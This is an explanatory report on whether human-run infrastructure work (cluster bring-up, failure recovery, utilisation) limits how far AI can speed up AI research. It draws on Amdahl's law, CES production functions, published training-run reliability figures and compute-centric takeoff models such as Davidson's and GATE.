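# Infrastructure engineering as a bottleneck in forecasts of automated AI research

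## What is infrastructure engineering, and when does one kind of work hold back the rest?

In artificial intelligence, infrastructure engineering is the work of building, launching, monitoring and repairing the software and machines that large training runs depend on. In a training run, an algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. AI companies use large runs to make the models they sell and to test research ideas.

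Infrastructure engineering matters to forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research. AI systems do a growing share of that research, especially coding. If people still have to keep the chips running once AI does nearly everything else, their work could limit how fast the research progresses.

### Software progress

AI improves partly because companies train with more computing power and partly because they learn to use it better. Software progress is improvement in what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes it to better algorithms, data and training techniques, which let a model reach the same capability with less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of this progress for language models, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 1,000 chips this year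 needs about 250 to 350 next year.

Forecasters care about this rate because AI could raise it without anyone building a new chip factory. Better AI does more research, which leads to still better AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether this loop could keep accelerating. The possible limits they discuss include the need for more computing power to discover better algorithms and the time it takes to train each new system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that a large speedup could outpace the ability to measure what new systems can do and to test safety measures, though it also sees reasons why progress might slow.

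### One large experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new arrangement of a model's layers would let it learn the same things with less computation. The researcher decides what comparison would test the idea, then writes the code or has an AI agent write it. Next come small test runs, which can expose a bad idea using little computation. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a first-hand account of training language models, includes the heading "Every big model starts with a small ablation." An ablation is a run that changes one component to measure its effect.

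An idea that survives may need a large experiment, a training run that uses a large share of a company's research chips for days or weeks. Such runs are rare and expensive. Lockwood, in *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, quotes figures from two AI research clusters, which are large groups of linked machines. Jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the GPU resources. Before the run can start, someone has to check that the machines work and free the chips, which usually means that other experiments wait.

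Engineers then have to divide the work among the chips, because a large model does not fit on one. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) distinguishes several methods by what each one splits:

- Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different portion of the data.
- Tensor parallelism splits the number grids inside a single layer. The pieces exchange results constantly, so engineers keep them within one machine.
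- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs and streams small batches of data through them.
- Expert parallelism spreads out the sub-networks of a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which only some sub-networks process each piece of text.

Large runs combine these methods, and a combination that works well in a small test often works poorly at full size. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers keep tuning the combination during a run. Small tests also miss some code errors that appear only at scale. Starting a run is slow too, because the GPUs must first set up the groups in which they will communicate. This can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025).

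The chips in a run compute in step, so a single GPU failure can halt the entire job, as *MoFa* (2025) explains. *FFTrainer* puts the typical time between failures for one GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. Across 16,000 GPUs, that means a failure every five or six hours on average, before counting faults in networks, disks and host computers. Wan and colleagues cite a report from Meta of more frequent hardware failures, about one every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs.

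Engineers limit how much work a failure destroys by saving checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which a run can resume. The run still loses any work done since the last checkpoint, and engineers still have to find the cause of the failure. At ByteDance, most failures leave an error message, and the company's systems detect these in about a minute and locate them in two to fifteen minutes. Other failures leave no message. In a "hang", the job stops making progress, and the standard communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting anything. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand. In another case, a GPU produced wrong numbers with no fault signal, and finding the machine took over eight hours of stress tests.

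To repair a run, engineers replace the faulty machine or undo a change to the code, then restart. On a job of 10,000 GPUs, the restart alone often takes more than ten minutes. Engineers also restart runs deliberately to change code or data, which accounted for 17.3% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted over three months. One ten-day stretch of training on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 separate runs. Utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that a run uses, rose during that stretch as engineers improved the code.

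When the run ends, or earlier if the outcome is clear, the researcher compares the new design with the old one and decides what to try next.

### The software part and the operational part

The steps divide as follows.

| Step | Software part of infrastructure engineering | Operational part of infrastructure engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the experiment | none | none |
| Code for the idea | none | none |
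| Small test runs | little | little |
| Getting chips | scheduling software | freeing and checking machines, dealing with vendors |
| Launch | parallelism, communication set-up | confirming that machines and network are ready |
| Watching for failures | monitoring tools | on-call duty |
| Repair and restart | checkpoints, debugging, undoing code changes | replacing hardware |
| Analysis | none | none |

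Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* groups writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as "engineering", as distinct from "research", which is choosing and interpreting experiments. Infrastructure engineering is narrower than "engineering" in this sense because it excludes writing the code that implements the research idea. It overlaps closely with "monitoring runs" and "hardware infrastructure operations", two of the more than sixty research tasks listed in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

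The distinction between the parts matters for automation because an AI agent that writes good code can, in principle, also write checkpointing code, but someone still has to carry a failed GPU out of the building or take up the fault with its supplier. The two parts are hard to separate in practice. The same symptom can come from either, and whoever responds has to work out which before fixing anything. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 41 crashes from illegal memory access to code that engineers had written and 21 to the infrastructure. Of 26 hangs, 21 came from the infrastructure.

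Some of this work is already automated without AI. ByteDance's system uses ordinary software to detect faults, remove suspect machines and activate spare ones. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, three simple responses (removing a machine, trying again, undoing a code change) dealt with about 64% of failures. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. The people who built the system reported that figure, which measures the chips' time and doesn't include the hours staff worked to reach it.

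### Amdahl's law

When one kind of work gets faster and another does not, the simplest way to calculate the effect is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/g)

Here s is the share of the original time that does not get faster, and g is the speedup of everything else. If dinner needs 45 minutes of preparation and 15 minutes in the oven, s is 0.25. A cook who prepares nine times as fast needs 5 minutes plus the same 15, so dinner takes 20 minutes instead of 60, a speedup of 3. Even with instant preparation, dinner would take 15 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 4, which is 1/s.

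Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the rule to science and finds that making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65%. For AI research, s would be the human-only share, the fraction of pre-automation research time spent on work that AI cannot yet do. If that were 10%, research could go at most ten times faster, however good AI became at the other 90%.

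Amdahl's law assumes that every part of the job must still be done, in the old proportions. Dinner fits that assumption well, but research may not. In the forum debate *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a participant who argues that the slowest step can hold back a complex process concedes that choosing experiments very well can make up for some slowness in coding and running them. A company with abundant AI analysts might prepare each large run more thoroughly and learn more from it, and so need fewer runs.

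### The constant-elasticity function

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law has a symbol for the share and one for the productivity, and it fixes the bottlenecks at full strength. Economists use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, in which their strength can vary. For two kinds of work, in quantities A and B, it gives total output as

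Y = [(1 − s)·A^ρ + s·B^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose AI makes work of type A faster by a factor g and leaves type B alone, and people divide their time as well as possible before and after. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, shows that output per person then rises by

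U = [(1 − s)·g^(σ−1) + s]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1 it becomes U = g^(1−s), the Cobb-Douglas case, in which each further gain in g always helps, though by less and less. The difference is large. The following values are for work of which half gets faster (s = 0.5):

| σ | Output gain if g = 10 | Gain as g grows without limit |
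|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.5 | 2.3× | 4× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2× | no ceiling |
| 2 | 5.5× | no ceiling |

For any σ below 1, the gain has a ceiling of (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)), because the term with g shrinks towards zero as g grows. At σ = 0.5, this is the square of Amdahl's ceiling. If AI cannot speed up 10% of the work, the gain is capped at 10 under fixed proportions and at 100 under σ = 0.5, but has no cap under Cobb-Douglas. Forecasters who agree on how much work stays with people can therefore predict very different gains if they assume different values of σ.

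There is some evidence on σ, but it concerns coding and all other research work rather than infrastructure and the rest. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Kwa points out that if coding once took half of researchers' time and had to stay in fixed proportion to everything else, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa concludes that σ between coding and other work is probably at least 0.5. But Kwa also considers it plausible that much of the new code is barely useful or exists because writing it has become fun, either of which would weaken the inference, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. Infrastructure could be a harder bottleneck than coding, because extra analysis can't restart a run that has stopped on a broken network switch.

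### Researcher uplift and R&D speedup

The formulas above give researcher uplift, which is how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), Ryan Greenblatt defines an uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have staff who worked four times as fast. This test is stricter than asking how much longer this week's tasks would take by hand, because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

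R&D speedup is how many times faster software progress goes because of AI. It is usually smaller, because research also uses experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on research runs, and faster staff do not bring more chips with them. Greenblatt's rough estimate is

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With the same chips, an uplift of 4 speeds up R&D by a factor of about 2.15. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would give a speedup of 1.5 to 2.6. By the same estimate, overall AI progress speeds up less, by a factor of about 1.75, because roughly a third of it comes from larger training runs, and faster research does not increase their size.

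Infrastructure engineering could enter this equation in two places. It is part of what research staff do, so slow infrastructure work can hold down researcher uplift. It also affects how much useful experimentation a company gets from its chips, since a hung run wastes chip time however fast anyone can code. The question is how much faster research goes if coding and analysis become very fast and infrastructure work does not. The assumption that infrastructure work will lag also needs checking, because AISI already lists fixing research infrastructure among the things AI agents do.

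## Can a large experiment finish sooner if people still run the infrastructure?

Infrastructure work that stays at human speed affects both how long one large experiment takes, from the idea to the analysed result, and how many such experiments a company's chips complete in a year. AI can improve one of these without improving the other. For example, it could increase the number of experiments completed in a year without making any of them finish sooner.

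### The time one experiment takes

*Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished, unsigned and undated plan for simulating how AI speeds up AI research, gives a simple way to add up the time. The code that goes with it has the name "takeoff_modeling_v2". Its formula is

total time = experiment design + software design + programming + (runtime × monitoring factor) + analysis

In the simulation, ten research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own values for the components, measured in weeks at the 2023 pace of research. When a team has analysed a result, the company's algorithms become more efficient by some factor. This makes its AI more capable, and a schedule set by hand determines how much the gain speeds up design, programming and analysis. AI never speeds up the runtime itself, but better monitoring shortens runs by lowering the monitoring factor,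 which starts at 1. According to a footnote, monitoring probably also causes delays, which the simulation leaves out.

The formula has no term for infrastructure engineering. Anyone who uses it has to count the work of bringing up a run either as programming, which AI speeds up, or as part of the runtime, which only the monitoring factor can shorten. Because the answer depends on that choice, a separate term for this work is better.

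In an invented example, a large experiment takes 13 weeks: 5 weeks of design, coding and analysis, 2 weeks of infrastructure bring-up (getting the machines, network, storage and code to work together at full size) and 6 weeks of runtime. If AI does the design, coding and analysis 30 times faster and people still do the bring-up, the 5 weeks shrink to little more than a day. The experiment then finishes in about 8.2 weeks, which is 1.6 times faster. Even if the design, coding and analysis were instant, the bring-up and runtime would still take 8 weeks.

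If AI also does the bring-up 30 times faster, the total falls to 6.2 weeks. If the run then gets 30% shorter, the experiment takes about 4.4 weeks, which is 2.9 times faster than at the start, and the run accounts for 95% of that time. If the run gets 30% shorter but people still do the bring-up, the experiment takes 6.4 weeks, so shortening the run saves about as much time as automating the bring-up.

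A 30% shorter run looks plausible by the estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI that could run and monitor experiments, as well as write the code for them, would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2 just by wasting less computing power. It would look for bugs before each run, watch runs live, stop them once the outcome was clear and raise utilisation. They write that at leading companies even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with no one watching. A 30% cut in runtime is a speedup of about 1.4, in the lower half of their range. They stress that the range is a guess, and they have since replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Project's more developed *AI Futures Model* (2025), which a later section covers.

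Raising utilisation is infrastructure work, but some of these savings don't depend on infrastructure engineers. For example, an AI analyst could read the learning curve and recommend stopping a run even if people still looked after the machines.

### The number of experiments the chips complete

Suppose the research cluster can fit only one experiment like the one in the example at a time, and each experiment occupies the chips for 8 weeks, counting both bring-up and the run. If other teams always have an experiment ready, the cluster completes 6.5 a year, however slowly each team writes code. A team that has to analyse each result before designing its next experiment completes only 4 a year.

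| What AI speeds up | Time for one experiment | Experiments a year, each waiting for the last result | Experiments a year, with other teams filling the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 weeks | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Design, coding and analysis (30×) | 8.2 weeks | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Those and bring-up (30×) | 6.2 weeks | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| All of these, with runs 30% shorter | 4.4 weeks | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Faster coding doesn't change the last column, because the chips were already busy. That column depends only on bring-up and runtime. Infrastructure work can therefore limit a company with a long queue of experiments more than coding ever did. The effect is smaller if engineers can do much of the bring-up on a few spare machines while another experiment uses the rest.

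Faster coding does let a single team keep nearly the whole cluster busy, a point Kokotajlo and Lifland emphasize. Companies now divide their chips among many teams, partly because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. With very fast coding, a company could give its most valuable project all the chips for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this alone would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

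The early simulation uses a cruder rule that allows each team at most three running experiments, so the ten teams can never have more than 30 under way. If every run took 6 weeks, they could complete at most 260 a year, no matter how fast they prepared them. A note in *Pseudocode for the model* says the cap should probably rise over time.

### What stops a run from getting shorter

Training goes in steps, one batch of data at a time, and each step has to start from the model the previous step produced. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that a step normally takes about 20 seconds. At that pace, a run of 100,000 steps would take about 23 days even without failures. Faster chips would shorten each step, but faster engineers would do so only by finding a better way to use the chips.

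More chips can share the work of a step, but they also have to exchange more results. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and its partners trained Apertus, an open language model. When the team added GPUs but kept the amount of data per step the same, efficiency at 4,096 GPUs was around 80%, so about a fifth of the added capacity was wasted. The team reached that figure only after much tuning. Distance also slows the exchange. In Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack.

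Another way to use more chips is to process more data in each step and take fewer steps, but this has limits too. Meta's engineers started training the largest Llama 3 model on batches of 4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) because smaller batches made early training more stable. They later increased the batch size to 16 million tokens.

A large experiment may also have to wait for computing time. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, for part of the model's training, work could continue only in night and weekend slots on the shared supercomputer, with schedules changing at short notice. AI companies own or rent their clusters, but their research teams still compete for chips with each other, with final training runs and with customers. Automation can do little to shorten these queues beyond getting more work out of the chips.

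### How much human work slows real runs

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on up to 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 47 were planned, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the other 419. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so perfect operation would have saved at most five and a half days.

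Other large runs look similar. *Gemini* (2023) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) give figures for training on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, though definitions differ slightly between companies.

| Source | Chips in the run | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemini* | "large fleet" of TPUs | 97%, up from 85% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,384 GPUs | over 90% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% |
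| Wan and colleagues (ByteDance) | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues (Meta) | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |

A run that already spends 95% of its time training can get only about 5% faster through better repairs. The companies reached these levels by writing software that repairs runs without waiting for a person. When some chips fail, the system behind *Gemini 2.5* keeps training on the others at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption now delays training by tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more. At Meta, a diagnostic tool that takes under five seconds identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers deliberately caused.

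People still have to handle a small number of hard cases. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 of 678 interruptions involved numerical errors, including cases in which a chip had computed wrong values without reporting an error. Engineers traced them to only seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one, they found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion in the model, had jumped to enormous values.

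AI is starting to take over some of this diagnosis. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that automatically detects anomalies and suggests a cause, which engineers still have to confirm. In early trials, AI agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the agents in ARGUS as work in progress. It finds the most direct evidence in TSGuard, another system, which learns from on-call engineers' records and diagnoses failures in production.

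The high percentages may also be too high for a typical large experiment, because they come from companies that had spent years building repair software, and mostly from training runs important enough to get the best engineers. Smaller organisations lose more time. Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, analysed a 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). In 17 cases where people restarted training, the median downtime was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53 hours. The long delays came from failures at night or at weekends. The median was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries succeeded, but that is a very small sample, and retries work best on faults that go away by themselves. Eight of the 12 series of automatic retries failed, one of them after 30 attempts in a row.

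A 53-hour delay adds about 5% to a six-week run but more than 40% to a five-day experiment. If large research experiments are short and nobody watches them at weekends, slow human responses could lengthen them by a much larger percentage than they would a flagship run.

### Runs on 100,000 chips

Bigger clusters lose a much larger share of their time to repairs, because they fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. With the usual method, in which every chip stops and restarts together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes. That can leave as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

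The engineers therefore divided the job into 12 groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, losing and restoring a group stopped the whole job for about 3 minutes. In each 18-minute cycle, the job would train at full speed for 8 minutes and at eleven-twelfths of full speed for 7, completing 80% of the training it would do at full speed without interruption. This figure is calculated from one short test. The engineers expect fixes to halve the part of the delay that follows a failure, but they have not yet confirmed that the fixes work.

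Going from 44% to 80% makes a run 1.8 times faster, a larger speedup than any gain in the table above could produce. *SPARe* (2026) proposes a different method and finds a gain of 40–50% in training time over existing ones, using parameters for a cluster of 600,000 GPUs. At this scale, the valuable infrastructure work is designing a new way to survive failures, and much of this software engineering doesn't require the cluster. Meta's team tested parts of its system by simulating 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors. It found that one component would take 9 seconds to determine which groups were healthy, and cut that to 0.7 seconds before the real GPUs were available.

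### The work before the run

None of these percentages include bring-up. The Coles and colleagues account is useful here because it covers the months around the run as well. Preparation for Apertus began in 2024, large-scale training lasted from March to early August 2025, and the largest model took about three months of that. The engineers met a series of faults that small tests had missed or could not reliably reproduce:

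- A defect in a compiler library made jobs crash at start-up, occasionally at small scale and almost every time at full scale.
- Other users' work slowed the shared storage, until the engineers moved the training data to faster drives.
- A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing machines. Its developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version approved for the supercomputer didn't include it.
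- During later training, two programs on the same machine sometimes tried to use the same network port. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale and 78% on 256 machines.

A storage bottleneck appeared on Lablup's cluster with 60 machines, though it had not appeared in tests with two to four. Five organisations had to pool their data to find the cause. In the same project, training stayed down for hours because nobody had renewed the software licences after some hardware was replaced.

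An AI agent could diagnose many of these faults and write the fixes. But Coles and colleagues needed 8 to 10 hours to build one new software package for some of their tests, and confirming the fix for a fault that appears only at full scale requires the full cluster. The thirtyfold speedup of bring-up in the invented example is generous, because part of bring-up is waiting for machines, and AI does not make that part 30 times faster.

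Research problems can also delay a large experiment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that training its models was notably unstable. The team found two techniques that prevented sudden jumps in the model's error but could not fully explain why they worked. AI that was good at research could help with such problems even if people still ran the infrastructure.

### Utilisation

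A run can train 97% of the time and still have low utilisation. If engineers raise utilisation from 40% to 60%, the same chips do 1.5 times as much useful computation, and a run of fixed size takes two-thirds as long. Unlike faster coding, higher utilisation both shortens each experiment and lets the cluster complete more of them.

Wan and colleagues achieved gains of this size by tuning the code during two long runs, raising utilisation by a factor of 1.25 for a conventional model and 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model. The code changes caused little delay because their system could switch 16,384 GPUs to a new version in about a minute, whereas a full restart took almost 13 minutes.

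The gains cannot go on for long, though. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites utilisation of 55.2% for an earlier ByteDance system on 12,288 GPUs. Perfect use of those chips would yield 1.8 times as much computation, and no real system gets there. By Greenblatt's rough formula from the previous section, 1.5 times the experiment compute speeds up software progress by a factor of only 1.2. AI that was brilliant at tuning code could collect this gain quickly, but only once for each design of chip and model. (It might also find algorithms that need less computation, but that is the research itself.)

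### When experiments have to follow one another

Researchers often need one result before they can choose the next experiment, so the length of each experiment matters even if a company can run many at once. In the invented example, a programme of six such experiments, run one after another, takes 78 weeks. Fast design, coding and analysis reduce that to 49 weeks, including 12 weeks of human bring-up. Ten times as many chips would let the company pursue ten programmes at once, but each would still take 49 weeks unless the extra chips also shortened the runs.

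*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, points out that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. Yet no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example of this technology.

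Trammell names two limits in AI research. Researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, which may be easier for AI copies that share code and experiment logs. Experiments also have "serial depth", meaning some computations must wait for earlier ones. More computing power adds streams of experiments, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each stream. Infrastructure engineering can count as such technology when it speeds up communication between chips, because more chips can then share the work of a step.

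Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the standard prediction of ever faster progress holds. If it improves more slowly, but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

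Trammell does not claim to know which case applies. The shortage of researchers has probably mattered more in the past, and hardly anyone has measured how far AI research can run in parallel. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much further the larger ones get in a fixed time. This test would measure coordination well but would be less informative about large experiments, whose length depends on how long the run takes.

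A company with spare chips can avoid some of the waiting by starting follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need, but the number of runs grows quickly. If each result could lead to any of four next experiments, covering three stages at once takes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 runs, 18 of them unnecessary. Reading results early takes less compute. If a team can tell after two weeks how a six-week run will end, it can start designing the next one, or stop the run and free the chips. Small experiments may also make some of the large ones unnecessary, as a later section discusses.

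Bring-up may get shorter over a programme if successive runs are similar, because a storage fault that engineers fix for one run stays fixed for the next. But research often involves trying something different. When the Apertus engineers moved from their 70-billion-parameter model to one with 8 billion, storage problems they thought they had solved came back, because the smaller model processed text faster and so read data faster, even on fewer machines. For *Apertus 1.5*, images and other new kinds of data required more infrastructure work, and a new form of reinforcement learning put a different kind of load on the system.

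## How do compute-centric economic models treat large experiments?

Compute-centric models forecast AI progress from the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Two detailed examples are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE model (2025). Both represent a large experiment as an amount of computing power or money. How long the experiment takes does not affect the research input, so the weeks of bring-up and runtime described in the previous section have no direct counterpart in these models.

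### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are any work that someone could in principle do remotely, plus the mental part of physical jobs. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. AI "could automate" a task if companies could profitably adapt to using AI for it within a year and had enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

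The model measures the difference in difficulty in effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can do 20% of the tasks would take 10^32 operations to train and AI that can do all of them would take 10^36, a gap of a factor of 10,000. The evidence for this is weak, and Davidson considers any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, so if two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, the factor is about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100.

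Better software, chips that do more operations per dollar, and more spending all increase the effective compute of the largest training run. At each step of the simulation, the size of that run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then contributes to research and to the economy, which further improves software and chips and increases spending. In the best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 with it.

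### From tasks to research input

The longer *Takeoff speeds report*, also by Davidson, measures yearly research input as the number of human researchers if people do all the research, and as the effective compute that runs the AI researchers if AI does all of it. For cases in between, Davidson splits research into many small tasks, gives some to AI and the rest to people, and combines them with the CES function from the first section. The default is ρ = −0.5, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 2/3.

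If AI has automated a fraction x of the tasks, research output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The lower value in each range applies if AI only matches people's output per task on the automated tasks and everyone moves to the remaining ones. The upper value applies if AI work on the automated tasks is unlimited. The tasks left to people matter more to total output as AI makes the others cheaper, much as education and healthcare have grown as a share of the economy while farming has shrunk.

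Davidson models experiment compute separately, by reserving a fixed share of research tasks for equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, this equipment is the chips that run experiments. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers without any extra equipment could raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The summary mentions the equipment limit for software research but gives no comparable figure.

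The two documents conflict on whether the simulation includes this limit. According to a footnote in the longer report, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments. That report still contains passages marked "TODO", so the footnote may describe an earlier version.

### From research input to software efficiency

To turn research into progress, Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model. "Endogenous" means that progress results from research inside the model instead of arriving at a preset rate. The "semi" reflects the fact that each improvement takes more research than the one before, so steady progress requires a growing research effort. The rule for software is

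growth rate of software efficiency = r × growth rate of cumulative research input

Each time the total research ever done doubles, efficiency doubles r times, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.

Davidson estimates r from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. Research input grew by about 20% a year, which gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, partly because researchers get much quicker feedback on a standard image test than on a kind of AI that nobody has built. At 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much research as the last.

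The value of r matters most once AI does all the research, because better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work gets harder, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. In Davidson's example, 100 million AI researchers double software efficiency in about a month. Davidson writes that bottlenecks from experiments become important at ten times that research capacity.

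### Run length, utilisation and infrastructure labour

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity as the inputs to its three production functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. It does not list run length, utilisation or infrastructure labour as inputs.

In these models, a company that uses 10,000 chips for one six-week run has the same research input as a company that uses the same chip time for thousands of small tests. If a run hangs for a weekend, nothing changes in the model unless the user manually lowers compute or productivity. The user could also represent higher utilisation indirectly, as more compute from the same chips.

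The model covers only part of infrastructure engineering. It includes the software work but doesn't separate it from other cognitive tasks. Davidson excludes physical labour, such as replacing hardware, from the measure of what AI can produce.

Outside the equations, Davidson says that the need for expensive experiments, or for repeating training runs that last months, could slow progress once AI does all the research. Davidson's own estimate of the time to cross the gap is about 30% longer than the simulation's, to allow for delays in putting AI to work, in moving people to other jobs and in unglamorous tasks such as gathering data. Infrastructure work would fit in that allowance, but the allowance is a single adjustment for everything the model leaves out.

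### If infrastructure comes last

Suppose infrastructure engineering makes up 10% of the cognitive work in AI research, and AI automates everything else first. Automating that 90% (x = 0.9) raises research output by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Once AI can do the remaining 10%, that upper limit disappears, and output can jump because AI labour is already plentiful. Automating infrastructure engineering last would therefore delay much of the speedup until the end.

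Even the factor of 10 may be optimistic. It requires everyone who used to write code or analyse results to move to infrastructure, which would then have ten times as many people. They could look after more runs, but ten engineers can't diagnose a single hang ten times as fast as one engineer can. Davidson assumes that people move to the remaining tasks without delay, and lists this assumption among the model's limitations.

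The cap wouldn't last long in this model, though, because AI learns tasks in order of the effective compute they require. If the tasks between 20% and 100% were evenly spaced over the gap, the last 10% would require about three times as much effective compute, or half an order of magnitude. At a recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, that increase would take six months, or less if AI is already speeding up research.

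The six-month delay is based on the assumption that infrastructure engineering is automated late because it is hard for AI to learn. It could also be automated late because a company won't let AI agents control its main cluster, or because the work requires physical labor. More training compute would not directly remove either obstacle, so the delay could last much longer than the model implies.

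Davidson also measured which assumptions most affect the time it takes to cross the gap. The strength of the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks ranked sixth of seven, well behind the compute needed to train AI that can do everything and the size of the gap. But Davidson varied how badly any unautomated task holds back the others, and did not test what happens when people have to keep doing a particular task for reasons specific to that task.

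### GATE

*GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, other equipment, and research on hardware and software. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest in AI. Users can choose how strongly human and AI work depend on each other.

The equation for software efficiency S belongs to the same family as Davidson's:

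(dS/dt)/S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

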